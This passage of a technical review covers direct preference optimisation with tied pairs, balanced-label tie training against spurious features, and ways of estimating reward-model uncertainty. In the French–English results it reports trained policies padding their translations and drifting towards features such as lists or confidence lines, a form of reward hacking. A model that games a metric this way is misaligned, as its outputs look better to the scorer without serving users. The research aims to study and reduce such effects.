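Accuracy fell as $\beta$ rose, to 58.5% for DPO-RK at $\beta = 1.0$. The researchers suggest that heavy regularisation makes it harder for the policy to rank outputs. But accuracy on clear pairs hardly changed (73.4%) while accuracy on ties dropped to 43.5%, which suggests a different explanation. The cut-off of 0.85 is much stricter when $\beta$ is large. It allows a tied pair's odds to change by a factor of about 4,800 at $\beta = 0.1$, but only 2.3 at $\beta = 1.0$. The $\beta = 1.0$ policy probably preserved the odds of tied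 pairs better, despite its lower score on them.

### Effects on translation and summarisation

The policy still improved on Chinese–English translation despite the smaller margins on ties. The next table shows each method's best BLEURT score and the smallest KL divergence at which it reached that score, leaving out the clear-pairs policy that broke down at $\beta = 0.1$. The starting model scored 61.6.

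| Method and training data | Best BLEURT | KL divergence | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 | 1.55 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 | 18.2 | 0.4 |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 11.7 | 0.5 |
| DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 13.3 | 0.8 |

Adding ties to ordinary DPO lowered its score by half a point. The tie-aware methods matched the best score of DPO on clear pairs at less than half the KL divergence. A higher $\beta$ might have narrowed the gap in KL divergence somewhat, since ordinary DPO's divergence was still falling, with no loss of quality, at 1.55, the highest value the researchers tried.

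The French–English results are less encouraging and are directly relevant to quirks. There were only about 800 training examples. DPO-RK's BLEURT scores stayed between 76.3 and 76.6 at every $\beta$, but its translations got steadily longer as $\beta$ rose from 0.5. At $\beta = 1.2$ they were 1.57 times the length of the human translations, and their COMET score was below the starting model's. DPO-D's translations were more than four times too long at $\beta = 0.5$, though not at most other settings. Ordinary DPO on clear pairs produced translations of about the right length at every $\beta$ from 0.5 up.

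The researchers call a large KL divergence a good indicator that a policy is exploiting BLEURT in this way, and they recommend ties as regularisation that prevents it. The French–English figures don't fit this account, because at $\beta = 1.2$ DPO-RK and ordinary DPO had the same KL divergence of 11.8, but only one of them regularly padded its translations. Each figure comes from a single training run on a small dataset, so the pattern may be due to chance, but it shows that a policy can stay close to the reference and still learn to pad its translations.

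For summarisation, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries ranked by people. TL;DR has no tie labels, so they first trained a DPO policy on the whole dataset and then labelled the pair with the smallest margin for each post as tied. That gave about 14,000 ties, or 15% of the data. A reward model called PairRM compared the trained policies' summaries with 256 human-written ones.

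At a KL divergence of about 10, DPO-D won 67.2% of these comparisons and DPO on clear pairs won 63.7%. At about 6, DPO-RK won 65.6% and DPO 59.0%. Each figure has a standard error of around three percentage points, so neither gap is convincing alone, but both are in the same direction. DPO on clear pairs caught up at higher KL divergences, and its best win rate, 71.5% at a KL divergence of 57, equalled DPO-D's best.

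Letting a policy identify its own ties sounds circular, so the researchers checked the labels by swapping the winner and loser of every supposed tie and training ordinary DPO again. Reversing useful labels should have lowered the win rate, but it rose from 58.6% to 60.9%, a difference of six summaries. DPO-RK and DPO-D, which ignore the direction of a tie, had win rates of 68.0% and 68.8% at the same $\beta$ of 0.3. Assigning a winner to these pairs seems to have done harm, whichever summary was chosen.

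### Equal scores, split verdicts and correct answers

Human annotators labelled none of these ties. The researchers say they could find no substantial preference dataset with human-labelled ties when they wrote the 2024 preprint, because annotation guidelines usually exclude them. They therefore chose what counted as a tie themselves, and that choice affects what a policy learns from the tied pairs.

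The 2025 conference version of *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* reports gains over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning. According to the paper's slides, the translation experiment used a second definition of a tie, in which a pair was tied if different automatic metrics ranked it differently. This is closer to conflict than to indifference, because one translation may be more fluent and the other more accurate. A margin of zero is a reasonable compromise, but a user who cares mainly about accuracy would want a different margin.

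For mathematics, the researchers sampled eight solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. If all eight were correct, they took two at random as a tied pair. This is the cleanest of the three definitions of a tie, since both solutions pass the only test that matters. It also adds problems that would otherwise be missing from the training data, because a problem the model always solves yields no pair of a right and a wrong answer. The slides attribute the gain to better preservation of correctness. The tie term does not involve wrong answers, so it can't directly preserve correctness. More likely, it limits how far the policy drifts on problems the model could already solve.

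*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization, which puts the Rao-Kupper model into DPO just as DPO-RK does. Its ties are pairs of UltraFeedback outputs with the same overall score from GPT-4's ratings. That score combines helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well an answer expresses its confidence, so tied outputs can have different strengths.

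One of their examples shows how an arbitrary label could start a quirk. The prompt asks what Ninette de Valois did professionally. Both answers say she was a dancer and choreographer who founded the Royal Ballet, and both scored 8.5. One also ends with a line stating 95% confidence. A widely used version of UltraFeedback, which reduces the scores to winners and losers, lists that answer as the winner. Apart from the order of the facts, the confidence line is the main thing DPO can learn from the pair.

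Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on sets of 20,000 pairs, of which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties. They report that *TODO* ranked pairs more accurately than DPO, both on UltraFeedback and on an outside benchmark, and did better on tests of conversation and reasoning. They set the threshold $\alpha$ to 0.5, which makes $\nu$ about 1.65. The model then gives two equally good outputs a 24% chance of tying and each a 38% chance of winning. A tie is never the most likely outcome at this setting, so the model always predicts a winner. They measured accuracy on pairs without ties, so it reflects how well the model ranks outputs but not whether it recognises equally good ones.

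Guo and colleagues also report gains when the training data has no ties, where the method reduces to DPO with a fixed offset and the loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta - 0.5)$. They think the offset helps because it accounts for noise in the labels. It is hard to see how, since the offset increases the gradient weight on every pair, whether the label is correct, mistaken or a coin flip. The weight rises from 0.50 to 0.62 when the margin is zero, and from 0.88 to 0.92 when the policy favours the losing output by 2. A larger target margin may still improve ranking for other reasons, but those would concern clear preferences rather than noisy labels.

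### Inferring ties that nobody labelled

All of these methods need a person or a metric to identify tied pairs. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) try to remove this requirement in *PLC-DPO*. They assume that each label in an ordinary preference dataset is in one of three hidden states: "clean", where the policy should learn the labelled preference; "flip", where it should learn the reverse; or "tie", where it should learn no strong preference. They use the policy's own margins as evidence of which state each label is in.

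For each pair, the method takes the DPO margin $\Delta$ in favour of the labelled winner, subtracts a running average of recent margins and divides by their running standard deviation. The result, $z$, is positive when the policy supports the label more than usual. Three scores follow:

$$s_{\text{clean}} = a_{\text{clean}} + \frac{z}{\tau_1}, \qquad s_{\text{flip}} = a_{\text{flip}} - \frac{z}{\tau_1}, \qquad s_{\text{tie}} = a_{\text{tie}} - \frac{|z|}{\tau_2}$$

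The constants $a$ set the starting preference for each state, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ control how quickly the evidence changes the scores. Exponentiating the scores and rescaling them to add up to one gives weights $q_{\text{clean}}$, $q_{\text{flip}}$ and $q_{\text{tie}}$. The loss is then

$$-q_{\text{clean}}\log\sigma(\Delta) - q_{\text{flip}}\log\sigma(-\Delta) + q_{\text{tie}}\log\big(1 + e^{|\Delta|}\big)$$

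Margins mean little early in training, so the method starts with ordinary DPO and introduces the correction gradually. It also mixes ordinary DPO back in whenever no state clearly dominates. This makes training more stable, but it also means that the method takes a pair's label at face value when the weights are evenly divided, even though such a pair is about as ambiguous as possible.

Across 57 combinations of training set, model and benchmark, *PLC-DPO* won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with DPO, and the next best method won 55.5%. A reward model judged the comparisons. On two relatively clean datasets, PLC-DPO's average was about 50%, so its advantage came from the other datasets.

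The tie state seems to have contributed little to this. In a test on a small model, removing it lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flip state lowered it to 51.6%. The tie state also gets little weight on real ties. Cho and colleagues applied a trained policy to MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair. The average tie weight was 0.081 when the annotators agreed on a winner, 0.090 when they were divided and 0.100 when most of them called the pair a tie. These differences are in the right order and, with more than 10,000 pairs, highly statistically significant, but the weight rises by less than two percentage points between unanimous agreement and a majority for a tie. Even in the latter case, about 90% of the total weight goes to the two states that have a direction.

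Cho and colleagues warn against reading the weights as calibrated probabilities that a pair is clean, flipped or tied, so a weight of 0.100 needn't imply a 10% chance of a tie. But the loss multiplies its tie term by this weight, so a small weight gives that term a small effect however the weight is interpreted.

The way the method centres the margins is probably part of the problem. The tie score peaks when $z$ is zero, which is where a pair's margin equals the recent average. That average rises above zero as training goes on. Suppose it reaches 2, with a standard deviation of 2. A pair whose responses the policy scores exactly equally then has $z = -1$, and the method treats it as a possible reversal. A test on pairs with exactly equal UltraFeedback scores fits this explanation. Their tie weight was only slightly higher than that of other pairs (0.094 against 0.084), but their flip weight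 was about 50% higher (0.194 against 0.127).

Flip weights can still neutralise a tie. If a pair gets equal weight on "clean" and "flip", the two terms push in opposite directions and cancel when the margin is zero, much as balanced labels would. This may be why the method performed well when Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the training pairs with exact ties. Its win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% with no added ties to 68.5% at 30%. With 5% added ties, the difference between the clean and flip weights was 4.5 times smaller on those pairs. Cho and colleagues did not repeat this test without the tie state, so it doesn't show which part of the method was responsible.

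A policy that checks labels against its own margins can also confirm its own mistakes. Cho and colleagues tested for this by reversing 20% of the labels at random. The final flip weights averaged 0.47 on the reversed pairs and 0.20 on the rest, so the policy detected many of the errors. Random reversals are the favourable case, because the policy can learn the right preferences from the correct labels, which outnumber them. If raters choose the numbered list whenever two answers are equally good, the policy learns to favour lists, so its margins agree with those labels and the method classifies them as clean.

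## Training on tied pairs with balanced labels

*PLC-DPO* and the tie-aware versions of DPO all add a term for ties to the loss. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) changes the data instead of the loss. Its method, tie training, adds pairs of equally good outputs to the dataset as ordinary comparisons and picks each winner at random. A developer could also enter each pair twice, once with each output as the winner. Either way, the labels are balanced, so nothing about the two outputs predicts which one wins.

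Training on tied pairs with balanced labels seems to add the coin-flip noise that other methods try to remove, but it helps because the loss reacts more strongly to a label that contradicts the policy than to one that agrees with it.

### Why random labels have an effect

Suppose the policy gives a numbered list a margin of 1 over an equally good paragraph. Training raises the margin with strength $1-\sigma(1)$, or 0.27, when the list is labelled the winner, and lowers it with strength 0.73 when the paragraph is. Balanced labels therefore lower the margin with an average strength of 0.23, and the two updates cancel only when the margin reaches zero.

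If the developer enters the pair both ways, its total loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta) - \log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Both terms are convex, meaning they curve upwards everywhere, and swapping the outputs leaves their sum unchanged, so the sum's only minimum is at $\Delta = 0$.

Christiano and colleagues' rule of counting a tie as half a win for each side gives the same loss, up to a factor of two. Moya and colleagues put it to a new use, weakening preferences that the policy has learned from other pairs. When two outputs are equally good, the policy can prefer one only because of features unrelated to quality, so shrinking the margin reduces the weight on those features. The outputs are equally accurate, so the policy's preference for accurate answers stays intact.

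Developers don't have to know which features are involved. If the tied outputs differ in tone, length and sign-off, training reduces the weight on all three. Shapira and colleagues' sycophancy penalty, by contrast, needs a detector for that behaviour.

Moya and colleagues used random labels in their experiments, but entering each tied pair twice, once with each response as the winner, is probably safer. A hundred random labels typically create a lean of about 0.2 on a feature by chance, and a large network that sees the same labels repeatedly can memorise them. Entering each pair both ways removes the chance lean and leaves no preference to memorise.

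### Where spurious weight comes from

The theory describes each output by a list of numbers, $\phi(x,y)$. Some are causal features, which determine how good the output is, and the rest are spurious. Moya and colleagues assume that changing only the spurious features never changes which output people prefer.

They also assume a log-linear policy, in which an output's probability is proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$. Training can change the weights $\theta$ but not the features. If $\tilde\theta$ is the change in the weights since the reference policy, and $\Delta\phi$ is the winner's features minus the loser's, the DPO loss becomes

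$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\tilde\theta\cdot\Delta\phi\big)$$

The last main assumption is that margins stay well below 1, which Moya and colleagues call the local regime. The logistic curve is then almost straight, with $\sigma(z) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac z4$, and the weights at which training settles satisfy

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi], \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}]$$

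The vector $\mu$ records how winners differ from losers on average, and the matrix $\Sigma$ records how the differences vary together. Take one causal feature, accuracy, and one spurious feature, the presence of a list. Scale both so that their squared differences average 1, and let $\rho$ be the average product of the two differences. The bonus for lists, in units of reward, is then

$$\beta\tilde\theta_s = \frac{2(\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_c)}{1-\rho^2}$$

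This bonus has two sources. If winners contain lists more often than losers do, $\mu_s$ is positive. Moya and colleagues call this mean spurious bias. If lists and accuracy tend to occur together, $\rho$ is positive, and some of the weight that belongs to accuracy goes to lists. They call this correlation leakage. They prove that either one generally produces a nonzero spurious weight, even with unlimited data.

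The important exception to "generally" is that the bonus is zero when $\mu_s = \rho\mu_c$, which happens when raters follow Bradley-Terry and care only about accuracy. Lists then win more often only because accurate answers tend to contain them, and training with enough data can separate the effect of lists from that of accuracy. The proof excludes this case as a coincidence, but it is a natural case to consider given the assumption about raters.

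The exception will rarely hold in real data, because even a slight bias among raters is enough to break it. Suppose $\mu_c = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$. Unbiased raters would produce $\mu_s = 0.05$ and no bonus. If some raters break ties in favour of lists and $\mu_s$ rises to 0.08, lists get a bonus of 0.08, which multiplies their odds by about 2.2 at $\beta = 0.1$. The exception also fails if the network measures accuracy imperfectly, because the presence of a list then helps predict which answer is accurate.

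More data of the same kind improves the estimates of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ but doesn't change their true values, so the bonus stays. Moya and colleagues split a trained model's shortfall after deployment into an estimation error, which shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ comparisons, and an error from the shift in correlations, which doesn't shrink. The second error depends on the data the model is used on. A bonus for lists does little harm as long as lists still accompany accurate answers. But training a policy can itself break that correlation, because a policy rewarded for lists will also put them in bad answers.

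### How much ties remove

Balanced ties increase only the part of $\Sigma$ that describes spurious features, which is the denominator in the two-feature example. They add nothing to $\mu$, because their labels favour neither side, and nothing to the accuracy terms in $\Sigma$, because the outputs are equally accurate.

Let $t$ be the share of ties in the training data, and let $k$ be the average squared difference in a spurious feature among ties, divided by the same average among the other pairs. If the spurious features vary equally and independently, the share of spurious weight that remains is at most

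$$\frac{1-t}{(1-t) + k\,t}$$

With 30% ties, up to 70% of the weight remains when $k = 1$ and up to 32% when $k = 5$. A list bonus of 0.2 would fall to 0.14 or 0.064, respectively. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy would then multiply the odds of a list by 4.1 or 1.9, compared with 7.4 without ties. Tied responses that differ sharply in irrelevant ways therefore reduce the weight much more than tied near-copies.

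The general theorem needs an extra condition, which rules out sets of ties that strengthen the push towards spurious features. The theorem also limits only the combined effect of the spurious features, so the weight on one of them can grow. For example, suppose lists have a bonus of 0.2, length has none, and differences in list use and length have a correlation of 0.5. If every tie compares a list with a paragraph of equal length, enough ties will remove the bonus for lists, but training will then give length a bonus of about 0.1, because length still helps to predict which outputs raters chose. Ties need to vary in many ways at once to prevent this.

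### Premises that large models strain

Causal and spurious features are hard to separate in real text. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) points out that changing a causal attribute can change a spurious one, and vice versa. For example, a numbered list may make the wax-removal instructions easier to follow, in which case part of its bonus is justified. Moya and colleagues reply that only their analysis requires separating the two kinds of feature, since a developer can collect equally good outputs without labelling each feature as causal or spurious.

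A language model can also change its features during training, while the theory only allows it to reweight them. Reweighting may be a fair approximation for a short round of preference training, but the theorems don't establish that.

The local regime is the least realistic premise. In the translation experiments with ordinary DPO, margins on clear pairs had a standard deviation of 12 at $\beta = 0.1$, far beyond the range where the logistic curve is nearly straight. Even some of Moya and colleagues' simulations with linear models left the local regime, and the formula then predicted too little spurious weight. The estimate of how much weight remains therefore depends on the approximation, but the pull towards a margin of zero doesn't, because the loss is convex everywhere.

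### Experiments

In linear models with five causal and five spurious features, the spurious weights fell as the formula predicts. The causal weights also moved about 80% of the way towards their values in a model trained without the spurious features. The benefits were similar when the tied outputs differed slightly in quality.

For a harder test, Moya and colleagues mixed causal and spurious features through a fixed random network, so that the model being trained didn't receive them as separate inputs. They then reversed the spurious correlations and measured how often the model ranked the better option higher. Without ties, accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. With 25% ties, accuracy rose to about 70% on the larger training sets.

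An accuracy of 25% is worse than guessing, so the model relied mainly on spurious features. This is probably because, in the published settings, one spurious feature tracked quality much more closely than any single causal feature did. The ties were also well suited to the test, because the two options in each tie had opposite values of the spurious features that the test reversed. Even after training on ties, the model did much better when those features agreed with quality than when they conflicted, although the gap in accuracy fell from about 70 percentage points to 45.

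In the language-model experiment, Moya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model, to choose between two hotels described in text. Price, distance, star rating and relevant amenities determined which hotel was better. The descriptions also gave irrelevant details such as street number, lobby size and number of employees, which had a correlation of 0.99 with quality in the training data. They trained the model with DPO on 5,000 clear pairs, then repeated the training with enough ties added to make up 30% of the data.

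The experiments used two kinds of tie. In "informative" ties, one hotel, chosen at random, had the best irrelevant details and the other had the worst. In "non-informative" ties, the irrelevant details followed the small remaining difference in quality between the hotels.

| Training data | Same correlation | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
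| With non-informative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The model trained with ties saw more data in total, but that can't explain the 10-point gap between the two kinds of tie in the last column, since the models trained on each kind saw the same amount. In a separate test with five runs per setting, accuracy under reversed correlations rose by 11 points when ties made up 10% of the data and by 22 points when they made up 50%, so half of the gain came with the first 10%.

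The 74% overall accuracy is probably slightly too low, because an overall average can't be lower than the model's accuracy both when the first hotel was better (74.5%) and when the second was (77.8%). With informative ties, the model also did unexpectedly better when the correlation was reversed than when it was removed. A model that ignored the details should do equally well on all three tests, and one that still gave them some weight should do worst under reversal. The model may have learned something more complicated than a smaller weight on each detail, or the pairs in one test may have been harder.

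*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* provides some support from a larger model. It trained reward models based on Gemma-2-9B-IT and gave a tie label to pairs that differed only in spurious attributes. Adding these pairs made the models significantly more robust than training only on pairs that differed in causal attributes.

### Finding pairs that are really tied

This method requires someone to decide which outputs are equally good, and Moya and colleagues call constructing ties at scale an open problem. They suggest editing an output's style while preserving its content when developers suspect a particular feature, and combining outputs across prompts when they don't. They also argue that approximate ties are enough if the outputs differ much more in spurious features than in quality.

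That holds for random mismatches in quality, which average out. The simulations with near-ties tested only these. A consistent mismatch is more serious. Suppose a judge likes lists and treats one as worth a small amount $b$ of quality. She will call a pair tied when the list is worse than the paragraph by $b$. Balanced labels push the margin on these pairs to zero, and the margin reaches zero when the policy also treats a list as worth $b$. Tie training therefore reproduces the judge's bias, and would increase the policy's weight on lists if that weight started below $b$.

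Training on tied pairs can still help when the judge who identifies the ties is more careful than the raters who labelled the other pairs. For example, a fact-checker could identify pairs of equally accurate answers where one merely sounds more confident. Balanced labels on those pairs would weaken the preference for confidence that hurried raters had introduced.

A judge this careful could presumably also say which answer is slightly better, but that verdict carries less information about quality the closer the outputs are, and an irrelevant feature is most likely to sway the judge when the differences are small. Replacing the verdict with a coin flip discards that information, but it also keeps the labels from favouring any feature.

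Developers could go further and build pairs in which the better output lacks the suspect feature. Each such pair lowers an unwanted bonus more strongly than a tie does, but the developers have to know the feature in advance. Ties stop lowering the bonus once it reaches zero, but these pairs keep lowering it, so too many of them would teach the policy to avoid lists.

The hotel experiment also doesn't establish how well the method works on human preferences. Every clear pair had the correct winner, so there was no rater noise outside the ties. Few real features have a 0.99 correlation with quality. Moya and colleagues defend the artificial design because nobody can vary causal and spurious features separately in ordinary preference data. They agree that the method still needs testing on natural preferences and larger models.

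### Why tied pairs made ordinary DPO worse

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* seems to contradict these results. When its researchers added tied pairs to ordinary DPO, performance fell at nearly every KL divergence in both translation and summarisation. They concluded that tied pairs harm task performance unless the loss treats them as ties.

Their labels weren't balanced. The winner of each tied pair of translations was the one with the higher BLEURT score, and each supposed tie in summarisation kept its original winner, so any feature that consistently raised BLEURT scores or that the raters consistently favoured could still gain weight.

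The same experiments come close to testing balanced labels, because DPO-D at a KL weight of 0.8 amounts to ordinary DPO at 0.4 with balanced ties. On Chinese–English translation, it scored half a point higher than ordinary DPO at 0.4 with one-way labels. The difference is small, but it suggests that the direction of the labels caused some of the damage.

The two groups also measured different things. The translation and summarisation tests measured performance on the task the policy had trained for, where a spurious feature can remain useful. In the hotel experiments, tie training barely changed accuracy on that kind of test and helped only after the correlations changed. Training on ties could therefore make a policy slightly worse at its training task but better at generalising, though the translation experiments didn't test for this.

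### When a forced choice does harm

Raters who toss a coin to choose between equally good outputs are in effect doing tie training. Their choices weaken spurious preferences on average, but rare features can still gain a bonus by chance.

If raters favour a feature when forced to choose between equally good outputs, their choices pull its bonus towards a value that matches their preference instead of towards zero. Suppose lists win 55% of these choices, which corresponds to a bonus of 0.2. If the clear pairs have already given lists a bonus of 1, the forced choices still reduce it, with an average strength of 0.18 compared with 0.23 for balanced labels. If lists start with no bonus, the same choices create one. Forced choices on near-ties therefore reduce the policy's existing bias when it is stronger than the raters' bias in the same direction, and increase it when it is weaker.

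Developers usually know neither quantity. Recording ties and entering each one in both directions makes the target zero in either case. This doesn't help with raters who always pick the list and never mark a tie.

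## Measuring what a reward model does not know

A reward model that estimated its own uncertainty could help developers identify margins they shouldn't rely on, even when no rater had marked a tie. An ordinary reward model can't do this, because it outputs a single number whether ten thousand comparisons support it or none do.

### Two reasons for a 50% prediction

Suppose 1,000 raters compare two equally good answers about candle wax and split almost evenly. Nobody can predict the next rater's choice, so the label uncertainty (aleatoric uncertainty) is as high as it can be. But 1,000 choices are enough to estimate the margin with a standard error of about 0.06, and every well-trained reward model will put it close to zero. The model uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty) is therefore low.

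Suppose two answers address a question about Welsh tenancy law, but the training data contain no law and no Welsh. Lawyers who speak Welsh might nearly all pick the same answer, so the label uncertainty is low. But the reward models have little relevant training data, so perhaps half of them give the first answer a 95% chance of winning and the other half give it 5%.

The average prediction is 50% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares several ways of estimating reward uncertainty, sets out a standard decomposition that can. If $p$ is the probability that one plausible reward model gives to the first output winning, and $\bar p$ is the average over all of them, then

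$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p) = \mathrm{Var}(p) + \mathbb{E}\big[p\,(1-p)\big]$$

The left side is the total uncertainty about the next label. On the right, the variance measures how much the reward models' predictions differ, and the second term measures how unpredictable the label is under each model.

| Pair | Total | Model uncertainty | Label uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle wax, 1,000 split labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
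| Welsh tenancy law, no similar data | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Near-ties can cause trouble through either kind of uncertainty. Suppose a rare sign-off wins 13 of 20 near-ties, and a numbered list wins 6,500 of 10,000. Both features get a bonus of 0.62 and have the same label uncertainty. But the standard error is 0.47 for the sign-off and 0.02 for the list, so chance could easily explain the first bonus but not the second. A method that tracks only label uncertainty would treat the two bonuses alike.

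A method that tracks only model uncertainty would flag the sign-off but not the list. Given enough labels, it would also fail to flag the earlier list bonus of 0.2 from a 55:45 split. Label uncertainty at least shows that raters were nearly evenly divided, but not whether their slight preference reflects quality or habit.

### One output or the margin between two

A reward model can be unsure how good two outputs are and still be sure how they compare. The variance of the margin is

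$$\mathrm{Var}(r_1 - r_2) = \mathrm{Var}(r_1) + \mathrm{Var}(r_2) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_1, r_2)$$

The covariance is large when the same errors affect both rewards. Suppose three reward models score the same two outputs:

| | Output A | Output B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Reward model 2 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Reward model 3 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation | 2.00 | 1.95 | 0.10 |

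The variances are 4.00 and 3.81 and the covariance is 3.90, so the margin's variance is only 0.01. Ignoring the covariance would give the margin a standard deviation of 2.8, which is 28 times too large.

Such large shared errors arise easily because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between rewards. Adding the same constant to all of a network's rewards changes neither the loss nor the optimal policy. Because the loss doesn't fix this constant, separately trained networks can settle on different ones. *RewardUQ* therefore trains its ensembles with a penalty that pulls the rewards towards zero, and describes this as a crucial step that developers often overlook.

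In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) illustrate the unreliability of reward models by training ten on the same data with the same settings. The ten gave widely varying scores to one answer about who created Superman. Scores for a single answer aren't enough to tell how much of that variation matters, since some of it may come from each model adding a different constant to all its scores, which cancels when two answers are compared. Their theory assumes that errors on different outputs are independent, which rules out this cancellation.

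*RewardUQ* bounds a preference by comparing the highest plausible reward for one output with the lowest plausible reward for the other. This is more cautious because it assumes that their errors always point in opposite directions. In the example, with bounds two standard deviations wide, the probability that A wins ranges from 0.05% to 99.97%. Bounds based on the margins would run from 50% to 60%.

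Errors don't cancel when they concern a feature that only one output has. If A is a list, B is a paragraph, and the reward models disagree about the value of lists, the whole disagreement remains in the margin between A and B.

### Ensembles

The most common estimator is an ensemble. Developers train several reward models from different random starting points, score an output with each, and use the average as the reward and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. The models should agree where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere, so an ensemble measures model uncertainty. For a near-tie, developers should calculate the margin for each model and take the standard deviation of those margins. An average margin near zero doesn't prove a tie, because the models may disagree, as they did about *Oliver Twist*.

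Training and running a full ensemble of five models takes about five times as much compute as a single model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) points out that all the models also have to stay in memory during policy training, so developers may have to use smaller ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes the computation as prohibitive for large language models and instead uses a model that predicts quantiles of the reward.

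An ensemble needs less memory when its members share most of the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them for each member, but every output still has to pass through the network once per member. Another method freezes the whole network and trains many small heads on its final embedding, the list of numbers that represents an output. *RewardUQ* used eight LoRA members in one ensemble and 20 small heads in another. It also tested dropout, which takes a single trained model, switches off random parts of its embedding and measures how much the reward changes.

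Small ensembles estimate the spread of rewards poorly. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) calculate in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that a variance estimated from five models has a relative error of about 71%, assuming the rewards are normally distributed. By the same formula, the error is still 32% with 20 models. An output can therefore look certain just because five models happened to agree.

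A larger ensemble doesn't help if its members share a mistake, which Hahami and colleagues list as a known problem. This matters particularly for noise on near-ties. Suppose every member trains on the same 20 labels, which split 13 to 7 by chance. Even with different random starting points, the members may all learn roughly the same bonus for the sign-off, so the ensemble may show little uncertainty.

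Some developers also give each member a resampled copy of the dataset, in which some labels appear more than once and others are missing. The 13–7 split then varies from copy to copy, so the members disagree about the sign-off, as they should. Resampling can't reveal a preference that most raters share, because nearly every copy will contain it.

### A Bayesian last layer

A reward model's last layer usually computes the reward as $\theta \cdot z$, the dot product of a weight vector $\theta$ and the embedding $z$. Developers can estimate how far these weights could change before the model fits the data noticeably worse, instead of training many versions of the weights.

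They start with a prior belief that the weights are near zero, find the weights that fit best, and measure how sharply the loss curves upwards around them. A sharp curve means that the data determine the weights closely. For Bradley-Terry, the curvature is

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{pairs}} p\,(1-p)\,(z_w - z_l)(z_w - z_l)^{\top}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the prior, $I$ is the identity matrix, $p$ is the predicted probability that the labelled winner wins, and $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the embeddings of the winner and loser. The uncertainty about one output's reward is $\sqrt{z^{\top} H^{-1} z}$. Replacing $z$ with the difference between two outputs' embeddings gives the uncertainty about the difference between their rewards, where errors common to both cancel.

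Suppose one component of the embedding is 1 for lists and 0 for paragraphs, and the two responses in each of $n$ near-ties differ only in that component. With a weak prior, $H$ is about $n/4$, and the uncertainty about the bonus for lists is $2/\sqrt{n}$. This is the standard error given earlier for coin-flip noise, so the method detects that a small sample of coin flips is unreliable, without resampling.

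The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and 0.045 for a pair with a margin of 3. A label on a near-tie therefore narrows the uncertainty about a margin more than five times as much as a label on the clear pair, even though the near-tie's label is much harder to predict. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work that left out this factor to save computation, so its version treats both labels as equally informative.

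The method measures model uncertainty with little compute. Developers can calculate $H^{-1}$ once, after which each output needs one pass through the network and a matrix multiplication. The method's weakness is that it assumes the embedding is correct. If the network represents a strange new output in much the same way as a familiar one, the estimated uncertainty will be low for both. Zhang, Ton and colleagues list reliance on the last layer as a limitation of their version, whose theory also assumes an infinitely wide network.

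Their version builds its matrix from the embeddings of individual outputs instead of the differences between them, so it can understate uncertainty about what raters prefer. Suppose every answer in the dataset ends with an offer of further help. Their matrix gives low uncertainty about such offers because they appear so often, but no comparison has tested whether raters like them, since both answers always contained one. In $H$, the offers cancel out of each difference, so the uncertainty about them stays at its prior level.

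### Heads that predict a mean and a variance

The third approach trains a reward model to output two numbers for each response, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, call their version PURM. They treat each reward as a draw from a normal distribution and average the Bradley-Terry probability over the possible draws:

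$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m)\big], \qquad m \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_1-\mu_2,\; s_1^2+s_2^2\big)$$

Adding the two variances assumes that the errors are independent. Raters don't supply standard deviations, so the network has to learn them from wins and losses. A smaller variance makes the label more probable if the means favour the labelled winner, while a larger variance makes it more probable if they favour the loser.

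For example, a margin of 2 with no variance gives the favoured output an 88% chance of winning. With a combined standard deviation of 3, the chance falls to 72%. The loss rises from 0.13 to 0.33 if the favoured output wins, but falls from 2.13 to 1.27 if it loses. A network that often misjudges a certain type of output therefore learns to give that type a large variance.

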